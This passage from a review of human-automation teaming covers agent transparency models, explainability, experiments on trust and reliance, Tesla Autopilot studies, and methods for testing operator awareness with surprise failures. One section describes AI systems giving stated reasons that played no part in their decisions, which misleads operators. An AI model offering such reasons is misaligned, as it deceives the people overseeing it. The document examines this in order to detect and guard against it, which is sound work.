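The revision suits agents that can learn from human input or at least interpret it. Chen and her colleagues considered adding a chat box to one of their simulations, but they would have needed either to train the operators extensively or to have an agent that handled ordinary language well. Language models have since made such an agent much easier to build.

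### Adding the person and the team

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already proposed that a robot should show what it has registered about the people it works with, as well as information about itself. He divided the information about the robot into four "models", which he illustrated partly with a search-and-rescue robot:

- **Intentional model:** why people built the robot and how it should behave towards them, including when it might override an instruction.
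- **Task model:** its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. A robot that hovers in one place looks faulty if the operator thinks it is flying home, but not if she knows it is checking a victim for signs of life.
- **Analytical model:** how it makes decisions. An operator who knows that it relies on ground sensors can take more control of its navigation if someone has tampered with them.
- **Environment model:** the terrain, weather, threats and time limits it has taken into account, and how they affect its performance.

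Two more models concern people. The teamwork model covers which tasks the robot does, which the person does, and the current level of automation. The human state model covers the robot's estimate of the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. With adaptive automation, the system might take a task away from an operator because it had wrongly classed her as overloaded. Showing her the estimate would let her correct it before that happened.

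The six models would not all fit on one screen. Lyons thought people could learn much of what they need to know about a robot's purpose and methods in training, leaving the display for information that changes during the task.

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) divides the awareness that people and AI systems need to share into awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork. For the dispatcher, the task includes the fire, the roads and the camp's need for water. Awareness of the agent means knowing what the route planner is doing and how far she can rely on it. Awareness of the teamwork means knowing who approves routes and what she and the planner are each working on.

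The 2014 transparency model deals mainly with the agent. A designer who used only that model could display the planner very well but neglect to show the fire. Endsley's division makes that omission easier to spot.

The National Academies committee proposed a similar scheme, in which the person and the AI system each need an up-to-date model of the task, their teammate and themselves. A system with a model of its own limits could alert people before it reached those limits. The committee warned that people and AI systems gather information from different sources and interpret it differently, so they can easily come to understand a situation differently, as the dispatcher and the planner did with the smoke. The committee drew heavily on Endsley's work, so its agreement with her is not independent support. It left open whether an AI system performs better when it tracks the state of its human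 teammates.

### Transparency during the task and explainability afterwards

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency works in real time, is part of the interface and covers everything the operator needs to know about the system. Explainability is often retrospective, focuses on why the system did something and is separate from its actions. Endsley's 2023 paper links transparency to situation awareness and explainability to people's mental models, their general understanding of how a system works.

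While the truck is on its way, for example, the dispatcher needs to know that it is taking the ridge road and will probably arrive at 14:50. After her shift, she might ask why the planner avoided the valley road all week. She could then learn that the planner treats every smoke report as valid for two hours, so she would know to check the age of the reports the next day.

The two differ mainly in timing and purpose, because both can include reasons. "Smoke on the valley road" explains the proposal, but the dispatcher needs it before she approves the route. The National Academies committee adopted Endsley's distinction and accepted that explanations can affect a decision directly when people have time to study them first.

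Researchers disagree about how much information about an agent an operator can use during a task. Endsley argues that systems that learn need more real-time transparency, because training cannot keep people's understanding of them up to date. Christopher Miller, who helped develop preset plays, argued in 2021 that people in demanding military work are too busy to evaluate an AI system as it runs, and should instead learn what they need during training and planning, or in reviews afterwards.

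Endsley's argument is stronger for the dispatcher, who has five minutes before the truck leaves, while Miller's is stronger for someone with only seconds to respond. But if a system changes too often for training to keep up and acts too quickly for anyone to follow its display, neither approach will keep its operator aware. Designers should then question whether they can rely on the operator to catch the system's errors at all.

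### When the stated reason is not the real one

A stated reason can mislead the operator if it played no part in the agent's decision. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, explained a conclusion by listing the rules they had applied. Such a list could be long and tedious, but it showed how the program had reached its answer. The route planner can likewise display its two-hour rule because it follows that rule.

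A deep-learning system may have no such rule to display. According to the National Academies, it may not be possible to explain how these systems work at a deep causal level. Developers can add a separate program that produces reasons for the output, but those reasons may be wrong.

Suppose a different planner has learned from ten years of dispatchers' decisions. The dispatchers avoided the valley road on weekday afternoons because of school traffic, so the planner does too. A separate program looks for a likely reason for the route, finds the smoke report and displays it. The report is real but had no effect on the route, so the planner still proposes the ridge road when the dispatcher marks the valley road as clear.

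Designers can run the same check before release by removing the stated reason from the input and seeing whether the output changes. The check can miss a real reason. If the smoke and the time of day were each enough to cause the detour, removing only the smoke would not change the route. If the route does change, the smoke mattered, but the displayed rule may still be wrong.

Projections are easier to check against results. If the display gives each of 50 trips an 80% chance of arriving on time, about 40 trucks should be on time. If only 30 are, the planner's estimates are too high. When a designer cannot confirm the system's reasons, the display can emphasize the data the system received, its projections and its record, and label any reasons as approximate. The dispatcher would still see that the smoke report was old, but she would not know whether it had affected the route.

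Even a correct explanation can go out of date. Endsley points out that developers may update a learning system every day, week or month. The National Academies committee called for research on ways to tell people quickly what has changed in a system's behaviour and reasoning.

### What the later proposals kept, added and left out

The later proposals kept Endsley's principle of transparency almost unchanged. In 2003, Endsley, Bolte and Jones had already defined transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". Her 2019 goals for AI interfaces still included understanding mode changes.

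Chen and colleagues added detail about reasoning, uncertainty and shared goals. The older principle was already that designers should show why the automation was acting, but Chen and colleagues broke this down into constraints, risks and trade-offs that a designer can put on a screen. Endsley and Jones had covered uncertainty in their book, though not in the eleven automation principles. Shared goals and two-way correction are a bigger change, because the older principles mainly concern what the operator needs to know about the automation and include little about what information the automation needs about the operator.

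They mostly left out how to divide the work. The transparency model assumes there is an agent and does not address whether the task needs one. Yet even with a perfectly transparent planner, the dispatcher could become as passive as the participants in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment. The National Academies report discusses levels of automation separately from transparency. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve articles on overseeing automated systems and asked whether every system needs to be highly automated.

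The proposals also do not limit the number of modes, and two-way correction can add more. A dispatcher who tells the planner to ignore smoke reports changes how it handles every later report. The dispatcher on the next shift may not know this and send a truck into smoke. The display should list all such instructions, and each should expire after a set time unless someone renews it.

The transparency model also doesn't specify who decides. If the designer changed "waiting for your approval" to "leaving at 14:05 unless you object", the display would be just as transparent, but the agent would no longer need the dispatcher's consent, and the dispatcher could only veto its decision. Saghafian and colleagues point out that an overseer needs the authority and means to intervene as well as an understanding of the system.

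*Human Automation Teaming*, a paper on a flight-planning aid, does specify who decides. Its model combines transparency and two-way communication with a rule that the automation leaves the person to execute decisions. Twelve airline pilots used the aid in a simulator to choose where to divert. The rule suits that decision because pilots usually have time to consider it, but applying it to every small action an agent takes would bring back rubber-stamping.

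## What experiments show about transparency, workload, trust and reliance

A dispatcher who can see that her route planner is relying on an old smoke report should be better at deciding when to overrule it. Researchers have tested this idea mainly by giving people an adviser that is sometimes wrong and varying how much of its reasoning they can see. People who see more of the reasoning usually make better use of good advice, but there is much less evidence that they catch more of the bad advice.

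### How the experiments work

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run many experiments with versions of one task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes it in detail. On each mission, the participant chooses one of two unmanned vehicles to search an area, comparing how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each measure varies between missions, and conditions such as rain along a vehicle's route can change its scores. A program called the Recommender suggests a vehicle, and the participant accepts the suggestion or chooses the other one.

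Suppose fuel has a weight of 80% on one mission. Vehicle 1 needs 30 units and vehicle 2 needs 35, but a storm on vehicle 1's route will add 10, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. The Recommender leaves out the storm and suggests vehicle 1. With low transparency, the participant sees only how much weight the Recommender gives each measure. With high transparency, she also sees its calculations as bars, with a symbol above each bar for every condition it included. She could notice that vehicle 1's fuel bar has no storm symbol, although the map shows a storm on the route.

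In both versions, the map contains everything she needs to find the right answer. The extra information is about the adviser, and it helps her catch the mistake only if she compares it with the map.

Researchers score how often operators accept good advice (hits) separately from how often they reject bad advice (correct rejections), because a single accuracy score can hide a change in either. The invented figures below are for an adviser that is right on 80 of 100 missions.

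| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Missions right | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| C | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88 | 1.9 | −0.7 |

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well people tell good advice from bad. Bias (*c*) measures how inclined they are to agree, and a lower *c* means more agreement. If *H* is the proportion of good advice that people accept and *F* the proportion of bad advice they accept, then *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve.

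People get the same number of missions right with displays A and B, but with B they accept four more wrong recommendations. That would matter a lot if using the wrong vehicle could kill people and changing vehicles unnecessarily only wasted some fuel. With display C, people catch no more errors than with A, but they accept more good recommendations, so a researcher can correctly report that C improves sensitivity.

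### Why trust is a poor substitute for correct reliance

In many experiments, participants also report how much they trust the adviser. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does with the advice. An operator may distrust an adviser but follow it because she expects to do worse alone, or trust it and still check its advice because a mistake would be serious.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens of experiments that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. People who trusted automation more did not depend on it significantly more. Changes in its reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence. Correlations between trust and compliance were also fairly low in the paper's own two experiments, in which students used an imperfect aid to steer a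 simulated ship away from collisions.

Correcting people's trust may not correct their reliance. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, an experiment with the unmanned-vehicle task, when their trust was inappropriate, some participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but higher transparency did.

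A display can therefore raise trust without improving anything. Even a change in reliance helps only if people follow more good advice, less bad advice, or both.

### Experiments with two recommended plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people carry out missions by directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent offered a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant used three displays, each adding one level of agent transparency.

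According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's summary, people used the agent's advice more accurately when the agent was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting more workload. They also rated the agent higher for trust and usability. This was encouraging, because a fuller display could easily have slowed people down. But the third display added both projections and uncertainty, so the experiment could not show how much each contributed.

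Follow-up work paid particular attention to showing uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, found that when the display showed uncertainty, people performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface, but seemed to find it less usable. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, concluded that transparency helped performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty might reduce usability and trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two experiments in which trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty.

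A designer who relied on the ratings might remove messages about uncertainty and lose the gain in performance. A message such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" makes a plan less convincing and takes effort to weigh, but it also shows the operator what to check.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) is the main report of the follow-up. Participants defended a base by managing a mixed team of vehicles with an agent's help. As in the 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, they used the agent's advice more accurately when it was more transparent, without taking longer or having a higher workload.

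### The Australian experiments

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. When the consequences were more serious, people checked the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations, but they reported a higher workload. More transparency did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload, but people checked the advice less and no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions.

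Loft and colleagues counted the reduced checking as a benefit, which it is if the display lets people reach the same judgement with less effort. But people also find mistakes by checking, and since accuracy did not improve, the experiment does not show that transparency helped them judge the advice better.

Later experiments in the series produced a more consistent pattern. The table shows the effect of more transparency in four of them. "No change" means no statistically significant difference.

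| Experiment | People | Adviser right | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 193 | 65% or 90% | More | No change | Lower | No change |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024 | 131 | 75% | More | No change | Lower | Higher |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 73 | 80% | More | No change | Not compared | Not compared |
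| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | 88 | 80% | More | No change | No change | No change |

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) used the strictest test, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Participants scored a hit only if they accepted a correct plan and also said correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. The less transparent display gave the automated adviser's final scores, and the more transparent one also showed how it had calculated them. With the more transparent display, hits rose from 88% to 94%, and the average time for a correct decision fell from 18 seconds to 13.5.

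With the less transparent display, people made fewer hits when the adviser was unreliable. This difference disappeared with the more transparent display, probably because people could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of going by the adviser's record.

Transparency protected people less against a reliable adviser's rare mistakes. With the more transparent display, which let them see the adviser's calculations, people rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the 65%-reliable adviser but only 65% of those from the 90%-reliable adviser (p = 0.02). The evidence that reliability matters more with a transparent display is weaker, because the interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant (p = 0.12). The 90%-reliable adviser also gave wrong information on only about 12 of its 120 missions, so each person's score depended on very few errors.

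These results fit the automation conundrum, since people seem to have examined a reliable adviser's calculations less closely. Even so, fewer errors could get through overall with a reliable adviser. If it proposed 10 wrong plans in 100 missions and people caught 65% of them, 3.5 would get through, compared with 8.4 if a less reliable adviser proposed 35 and people caught 76%.

### Letting people choose when to see more

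In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people look at the adviser's reasoning more carefully when they have asked to see it. They let participants choose between low and high transparency on each mission, and compared this with displays that stayed at one level.

Participants chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared at once and added little clutter. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Twelve of the 73 participants never chose it.

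Letting participants choose the level of transparency did not make their use of the advice more accurate in either experiment. In the second, they trusted the adviser more when they could choose than when they had only the low-transparency display (p = 0.03), so trust again rose without better reliance. A designer who puts reasons behind a "show more" button should therefore expect many operators not to press it, even when an error would be serious.

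Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues suggest in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) that it might work better to give operators the extra information without a recommendation and let them decide for themselves. Most transparency experiments provide both, and the recommendation may itself encourage people to agree with it. Endsley likewise advises supporting operators' awareness rather than supplying decisions.

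### What the pooled results show

Reviewers have reached different conclusions, partly because they selected different experiments. In 2020, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft published one of the first reviews, covering five experiments. They saw emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately and possible evidence that it improves awareness. They also noted that it might increase workload, based on pupil size in one experiment. More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

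van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched more widely. Starting from 1,714 search results, they selected 17 experiments on safety-critical work, about half of them military. The overall trend favoured transparency. It was clearest when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised an agent that was doing a task, where transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload. They did not draw the same conclusion about people who only monitored.

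The most favourable results come from a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which Pharmer and colleagues summarise. The analysis covered normal operation and responses to failures. It found that transparency had a large effect on the accuracy of people and automation working together and a medium effect on their speed. Transparency also increased situation awareness and people's dependence on the automation.

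Rajabiyazdi, in doctoral research at the University of Toronto, carried out a separate meta-analysis of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still improve performance, since ten studies with varied results may leave the average too uncertain to tell. But her result means that the large effect in the other meta-analysis depends to some extent on which experiments the researchers included and how they measured performance.

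Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six data sets from their own unmanned-vehicle task, which avoids comparing very different jobs. On average, high transparency led to more hits, better sensitivity, faster decisions, lower workload, and higher trust and usability. It did not increase correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the adviser. In the invented table, the pooled result looks like a move from display A to display C.

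Six similar experiments from one laboratory show that the pattern is repeatable for this task, but it may not hold for other tasks. Such a display would help operators whose main mistake is not following good advice, but it may do little for operators whose main duty is to stop the occasional dangerous recommendation.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much time people had. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. Transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. Twelve seconds may not be enough time to compare a graph with a map.

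The effects of transparency also depend on how the information is displayed. Gegoff and colleagues found that operators made faster decisions and had lower workload with more transparency, whereas several earlier experiments found no benefit to workload. They thought the results differed because they had used icons and graphs, while others had usually added text. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found that results varied with how far designers had integrated the information into the operator's main display. "High transparency" may therefore mean glancing at a bar in one experiment and reading several lines of text in another.

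Experiments disagree especially sharply about the effects of showing an adviser's confidence. In the 2024 experiment, half the participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that this meant 90% or 60%. This did not help overall. When the Recommender was less confident, people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and took longer.

McGuirl and Sarter had found a benefit in 2006, when pilots who saw an icing aid's current confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the pilots' aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by doing the opposite of what it advised. The Recommender was right 90% of the time at its higher confidence level and still right 60% of the time when "somewhat" confident. Each level appeared on half the missions,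 so someone who accepted all the advice would be right on 75% of them. Someone who rejected all the less confident advice would be right on only 65% (half of 90% plus half of 40%), so low confidence was a reason to check the advice rather than reject it automatically.

People also need practice with a detailed display. In the first of the 2025 experiments, low- and high-transparency missions came in random order, which may have kept participants from settling on a way of using the graphs. In the second, each display had its own block of 50 missions. In the first block, sensitivity did not differ between participants using the two displays, but in the last block it was better among those using the high-transparency display (p = 0.03). A short trial could therefore underestimate how much a display helps someone who uses it every day.

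In the experiment reported in *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency improved accuracy only for people who were better at controlling their attention. An operator's ability to concentrate also varies during a shift, but the experiment did not test whether these people lose the benefit when they are tired or distracted.

Explaining an aid beforehand may sometimes work better than adding to its display. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students which factors a collision-avoidance aid considered, including the rules on which way ships should turn. The students followed its advice more and steered more safely than people in an earlier experiment. However, the earlier version of the aid had not taken those rules into account, so the improvement may not be due to the explanation alone. In the second experiment, confidence ratings beside each recommendation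 brought no benefit. The results give some support to Miller's view that people in demanding work should learn about an AI system before they use it.

### Performance is not the same as awareness

Most of the Australian results concern performance, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft say they did not measure situation awareness. A participant could send the right vehicle without understanding the mission well, by accepting a recommendation that happened to be right. Gegoff and colleagues came closer to measuring situation awareness by asking whether the adviser's information was accurate, but this tests awareness of the adviser more than of the wider situation.

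The reviews by van de Merwe and colleagues and by Sargent and colleagues provide more direct evidence on awareness, and both reported improvements. However, researchers do not always mean the same thing by "awareness". The robot experiment in Chen and colleagues' 2018 paper concerned people's understanding of the robot's reasoning, while Wang and colleagues asked drivers to rate their own awareness.

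The unmanned-vehicle task also differs from the situation that worried Endsley, because participants had to make a decision every minute or less and were never out of the loop for long. The experiments test how well an active person judges advice, not whether someone who has watched a machine work correctly for three hours will notice when it fails. Van de Merwe and colleagues described using transparency to reduce the automation conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation as a potential "free lunch". If transparency could do this, it would also reduce the lumberjack effect, but these experiments cannot establish that.

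### Students and professionals

Most participants in the Australian experiments were students who spent about two and a half hours on the task, including training. They had practised only 20 missions by hand before they began using the adviser, and their performance was still improving at the end. Each did one task on one screen and received feedback after every decision. Real operators often learn whether a decision was right only much later, and have other work to attend to at the same time.

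Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that the few studies of professionals in more realistic settings have generally supported transparency. These studies include nuclear control room experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson published in 2021. This support is notable because the two researchers had argued that laboratory findings on levels of automation did not carry over to such workplaces.

Professionals also tend to use transparency differently. They often supervise automation so that they can step in if necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting a series of recommendations. Skraaning and Jamieson's work suggests that designers can readily apply the principle to the automation of single components, such as a valve. The effects of making a whole plant's automation transparent are less predictable, because it can change people's roles, the division of tasks and how the crew works together.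 An experiment with one student at one screen cannot reveal such changes. For example, if a new display lets a supervisor follow the automation herself, the operator who used to report to her on it may stop watching it as closely.

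## Testing whether operators stay aware

The transparency experiments did not show how well an operator copes with a failure after hours of uneventful monitoring. A designer can find out by inspecting the design against the principles, checking what operators know during realistic work, and then making the automation fail without warning. Inspection should come first because it takes little effort and can catch simple problems, such as a mode label that is hard to read, before thirty people go through a simulator.

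### Inspecting the design

The inspector takes each mode of the automation in turn and works through switching it on, using it normally and unexpectedly having to take over. The interface features in Endsley's oversight model can serve as questions:

- Does the display clearly show the information the operator needs?
- Would she notice a change of mode, or that the automation was near its limits, if she were not looking for it?
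- Does the design help her to switch the automation on, and to take over when it stops unexpectedly?
- Can she tell what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next?

The inspector should write down the evidence for each answer. "Mode salience: poor" is less useful to a designer than "the only sign that steering had stopped was a small grey symbol".

Some problems appear only when functions interact in ordinary use. To find them, someone should use the system for several weeks and log every surprise, noting what they expected, what happened, what the display showed and how they discovered the mismatch.

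### Endsley's six months with a Tesla

Endsley assessed her own situation awareness while driving her Tesla Model S, whose Autopilot could steer and control the speed while she supervised it. She recorded her experiences over six months and published the results in 2017. Her findings are evidence that the car fell short of at least four of the principles.

| Principle | What Endsley found |
|---|---|
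| Keep the operator in control and in the loop | A series of separate commands replaced continuous control, and the driver was susceptible to distraction |
| Avoid multiplying modes | Modes interacted in unexpected ways |
| Make modes and system states salient | She was sometimes confused about the mode |
| Make the automation transparent | The automation made unexpected transitions, and drivers could have trouble learning how it worked |

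According to *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla*, Endsley attributed the mode confusion to a lack of noticeable audio warnings. An inspector could therefore check which mode changes make a sound.

*Acclimatizing to automation*, by Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, reports that Endsley also found a benefit. Her awareness increased with the automation on because she could give more attention to traffic and road signs. But she also had lapses of attention, and her awareness varied more. An average can hide these lapses. Suppose a driver's awareness is always 7 out of 10 when she drives by hand. With automation, it is 9 for 90% of the time and 2 for the rest, so her average rises to 8.3. If the automation fails during a lapse, she is much worse off than if she had been driving by hand.

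Endsley's ratings of trust, satisfaction and usefulness rose between the first two months and the last two. Her workload was low from the start, averaging 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 5 in the first two months and 1.0 in the next two. One would expect trust to grow and workload to fall before a driver starts watching less, but these ratings do not show that Endsley watched less.

The study had one driver, who was an expert on the problems she was looking for and who rated herself. She may have noticed more problems than an ordinary driver would, or avoided some that an ordinary driver would have had. Her log is good evidence that these problems can occur, but it cannot show how common they are. It also describes an early version of the software, and Tesla kept changing the car's behaviour through updates. An inspector should repeat the relevant checks after every update that changes what the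 automation does or displays.

### What other studies of Tesla drivers found

Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, analysed videos of twelve people driving a Model S with similarly early software for about 40 minutes on public roads. If a driver's hands were off the wheel for 60 seconds, the car displayed a request to hold the wheel. This message appeared 20 times, to eleven of the twelve drivers. Seven times, the driver did not respond within 15 seconds, and the car sounded a tone. One driver seemed confused by the tone and took hold of the wheel only when the safety driver in the passenger seat intervened, after 77 seconds hands-free.

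Four of the drivers were mistaken about the mode at least once. One wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the motorway by itself and kept both hands near the wheel, but a slight push on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." An observer who recorded only the takeover would have counted it as a success and missed the driver's mistake about the mode.

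Banks and colleagues concluded that designers should either leave the driver in control of the speed, the steering or both, or remove her from the task entirely. That is a broad conclusion to draw from twelve short drives. But the researchers prompted these drivers to hand over and resume control during the trip, which probably kept them more involved than someone on an ordinary commute.

There is also evidence that Autopilot drivers stay alert. Slashdot's *MIT Study* summarises research covering 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, in which drivers did not respond slowly to any of 8,682 "tricky situations". If all of these occurred on Autopilot, the drivers met one about every 13 miles. The automation conundrum implies that such frequent problems may have kept the drivers alert, so the result is weak evidence that drivers would stay alert with more reliable automation. Also, if researchers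 identify difficult situations by looking for takeovers, they will miss any that the driver never noticed.

### Asking operators what they know

Mantua (2023) notes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that systems under test often have to maintain or improve operators' awareness, but that there is no single standard measure of it and testers sometimes choose poor ones. The two best-known ways to test awareness directly are to stop the task and ask operators questions, or to ask the questions while the task continues.

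Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks her about the situation, then compares her answers with the simulator's records. Endsley found in two early studies that the interruptions did not disturb people's normal behaviour.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the displays stay visible while the tester asks one question at a time and measures how quickly the operator answers. This works where the task can't be frozen, such as in a working control room. But answering adds to the operator's workload, and a slow answer may mean that she is busy rather than unaware.

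Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared how sensitive the two methods are to differences in awareness and how well they predict performance. Before the main test, a tester can check a set of questions for sensitivity by hiding an important piece of information from a few participants. If their scores don't fall, the questions are too easy or cover the wrong things.

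To test automation, the questions must cover the automation as well as the situation around it. For a partly automated car, they might be:

| Level of awareness | About the road | About the automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Is there a vehicle in the lane to your left? | Is the car steering at the moment? |
| 2. Understanding | Why is the traffic ahead slowing? | Can the car see the lane markings well enough to keep steering? |
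| 3. Projection | Will you have to brake in the next ten seconds? | What will the car do if the lane markings end? |

If a driver answers the questions in the middle column well but those in the right-hand column badly, she has used her spare attention to watch the traffic and has lost track of what her own car is doing. Banks and colleagues thought Autopilot could cause this, because drivers who look outside more may look at the instruments less.

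The tester should ask questions in both busy and quiet periods. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased.

### Why self-ratings can mislead

It is much easier to ask operators how aware they feel, but someone who has missed a hazard does not know to lower her rating. A common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), has a further problem when people use it to judge automation. Participants rate their understanding of the situation, the demand it made on their attention, and the supply of attention they had available. The overall score is:

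understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a driver rates demand, supply and understanding at 5 out of 7 after driving by hand, for a score of 5. After driving with automation, she gives the same ratings for understanding and supply but rates demand at 2. Her score rises to 8 because the drive felt easier, and a tester who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the automation had improved her awareness.

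Operators may also be aware of things that do not help them supervise. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla drivers told interviewers that Autopilot increased their awareness of their surroundings. One spent much of the time counting other drivers who were on their phones. That driver was looking around but might still have been slow to notice that Autopilot had switched off.

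Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside the questions. If operators rate themselves as more aware while their answers get worse, the designer has found a problem that operators are unlikely to report.

### Making the automation fail once

Testers usually have to create failures, because ordinary use produces too few. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) followed 120 drivers over 216,585 miles. Even if the automation had been on the whole time, a failure that happens once in 10,000 miles would have occurred only about 22 times, so most drivers would never have experienced it.

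The failure must also come as a surprise. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) told 30 people that a simulated car could not steer around stopped vehicles, then had them encounter four in each of three drives. This suited a study of trust and performance on a secondary task, but it could not show how people respond to a limit they do not know about. Even without such a briefing, people watch more closely after a first failure, so only the first resembles a failure after months of trouble-free operation.

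A tester could run the trial like this:

1. Choose a failure that could really happen and would cause harm if nobody stepped in. At least one group should face a failure with no alarm. In the fatal Florida crash of May 2016, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) records that the Tesla's Autopilot was on and that the car neither warned the driver nor braked.
2. Use a simulator, so that a missed failure hurts nobody. Tell participants that they will be using the automation in realistic conditions and may stop at any time, but do not mention a failure. Explain it afterwards, and ask them not to tell colleagues who have yet to take part.
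3. Let the automation work correctly for long enough that people settle into their usual way of supervising it, and give them the other tasks they would have at work.
4. Make it fail once, and record when each person detects the failure, diagnoses it and recovers.
5. Have another group do the task by hand and face the same underlying problem. If they respond just as slowly, the automation may not be to blame.

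Questions about the automation can remind people to monitor it. The tester should therefore question one group of participants and make the automation fail for another, or cause the failure before asking any questions.

Detection ends with the first clear sign that the operator has noticed something, such as a remark or a hand moving to the controls. Diagnosis ends when she names the cause or does something that makes sense only for that cause. Recovery ends when the system is back within safe limits. Suppose a controller that keeps a tank's water at a set level starts to misread the flow, and the operators have 10 minutes before the tank runs low. Three operators might spend that time as follows.

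| Operator | Detection | Diagnosis | Recovery | Total | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 min | 1 min | 1.5 min | 9.5 min | A more noticeable signal, or a more active part in the task |
| B | 1 min | 7 min | 1.5 min | 9.5 min | A display of the readings the controller is using |
| C | 1 min | 1 min | 7.5 min | 9.5 min | Practice at manual control, or simpler controls |

All three operators succeed with half a minute to spare. A tester who recorded only the total time would see no difference between them and might add a louder alarm, which would help only operator A.

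### How many people to test

If 30 people each face one surprise failure and all of them notice it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, or about one operator in ten, at 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people all notice the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives a quick approximation.

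| People tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 30 misses the failure, the limit rises to about 15%.

Testers cannot solve this by giving each of the 30 people ten failures and counting 300 trials. Suppose six people miss their first failure, but everyone is then alert and catches the rest. The miss rate is 2% across all trials but 20% for the first failure, the only one that came as a surprise. The MIT figures have the same problem because each driver contributed many situations.

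Comparing two designs takes even more people. If one design has a true miss rate of 10% and the other 30%, a test with 30 people per design has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. About 60 per design would raise that chance to 80%. Detection times can reveal a difference with fewer people, because they distinguish an operator who noticed at once from one who noticed just in time.

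Few organisations can spare 299 trained operators, or even 59, but a small test is still worth running because it is likely to expose a bad design. If one operator in five would miss the failure, a test with 12 people has a 93% chance of catching at least one miss. If all 12 notice the failure, the miss rate could still be as high as 22%, so the designer should not rely on the operator as the only safeguard against serious harm.

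### Signs of trouble behind good routine performance

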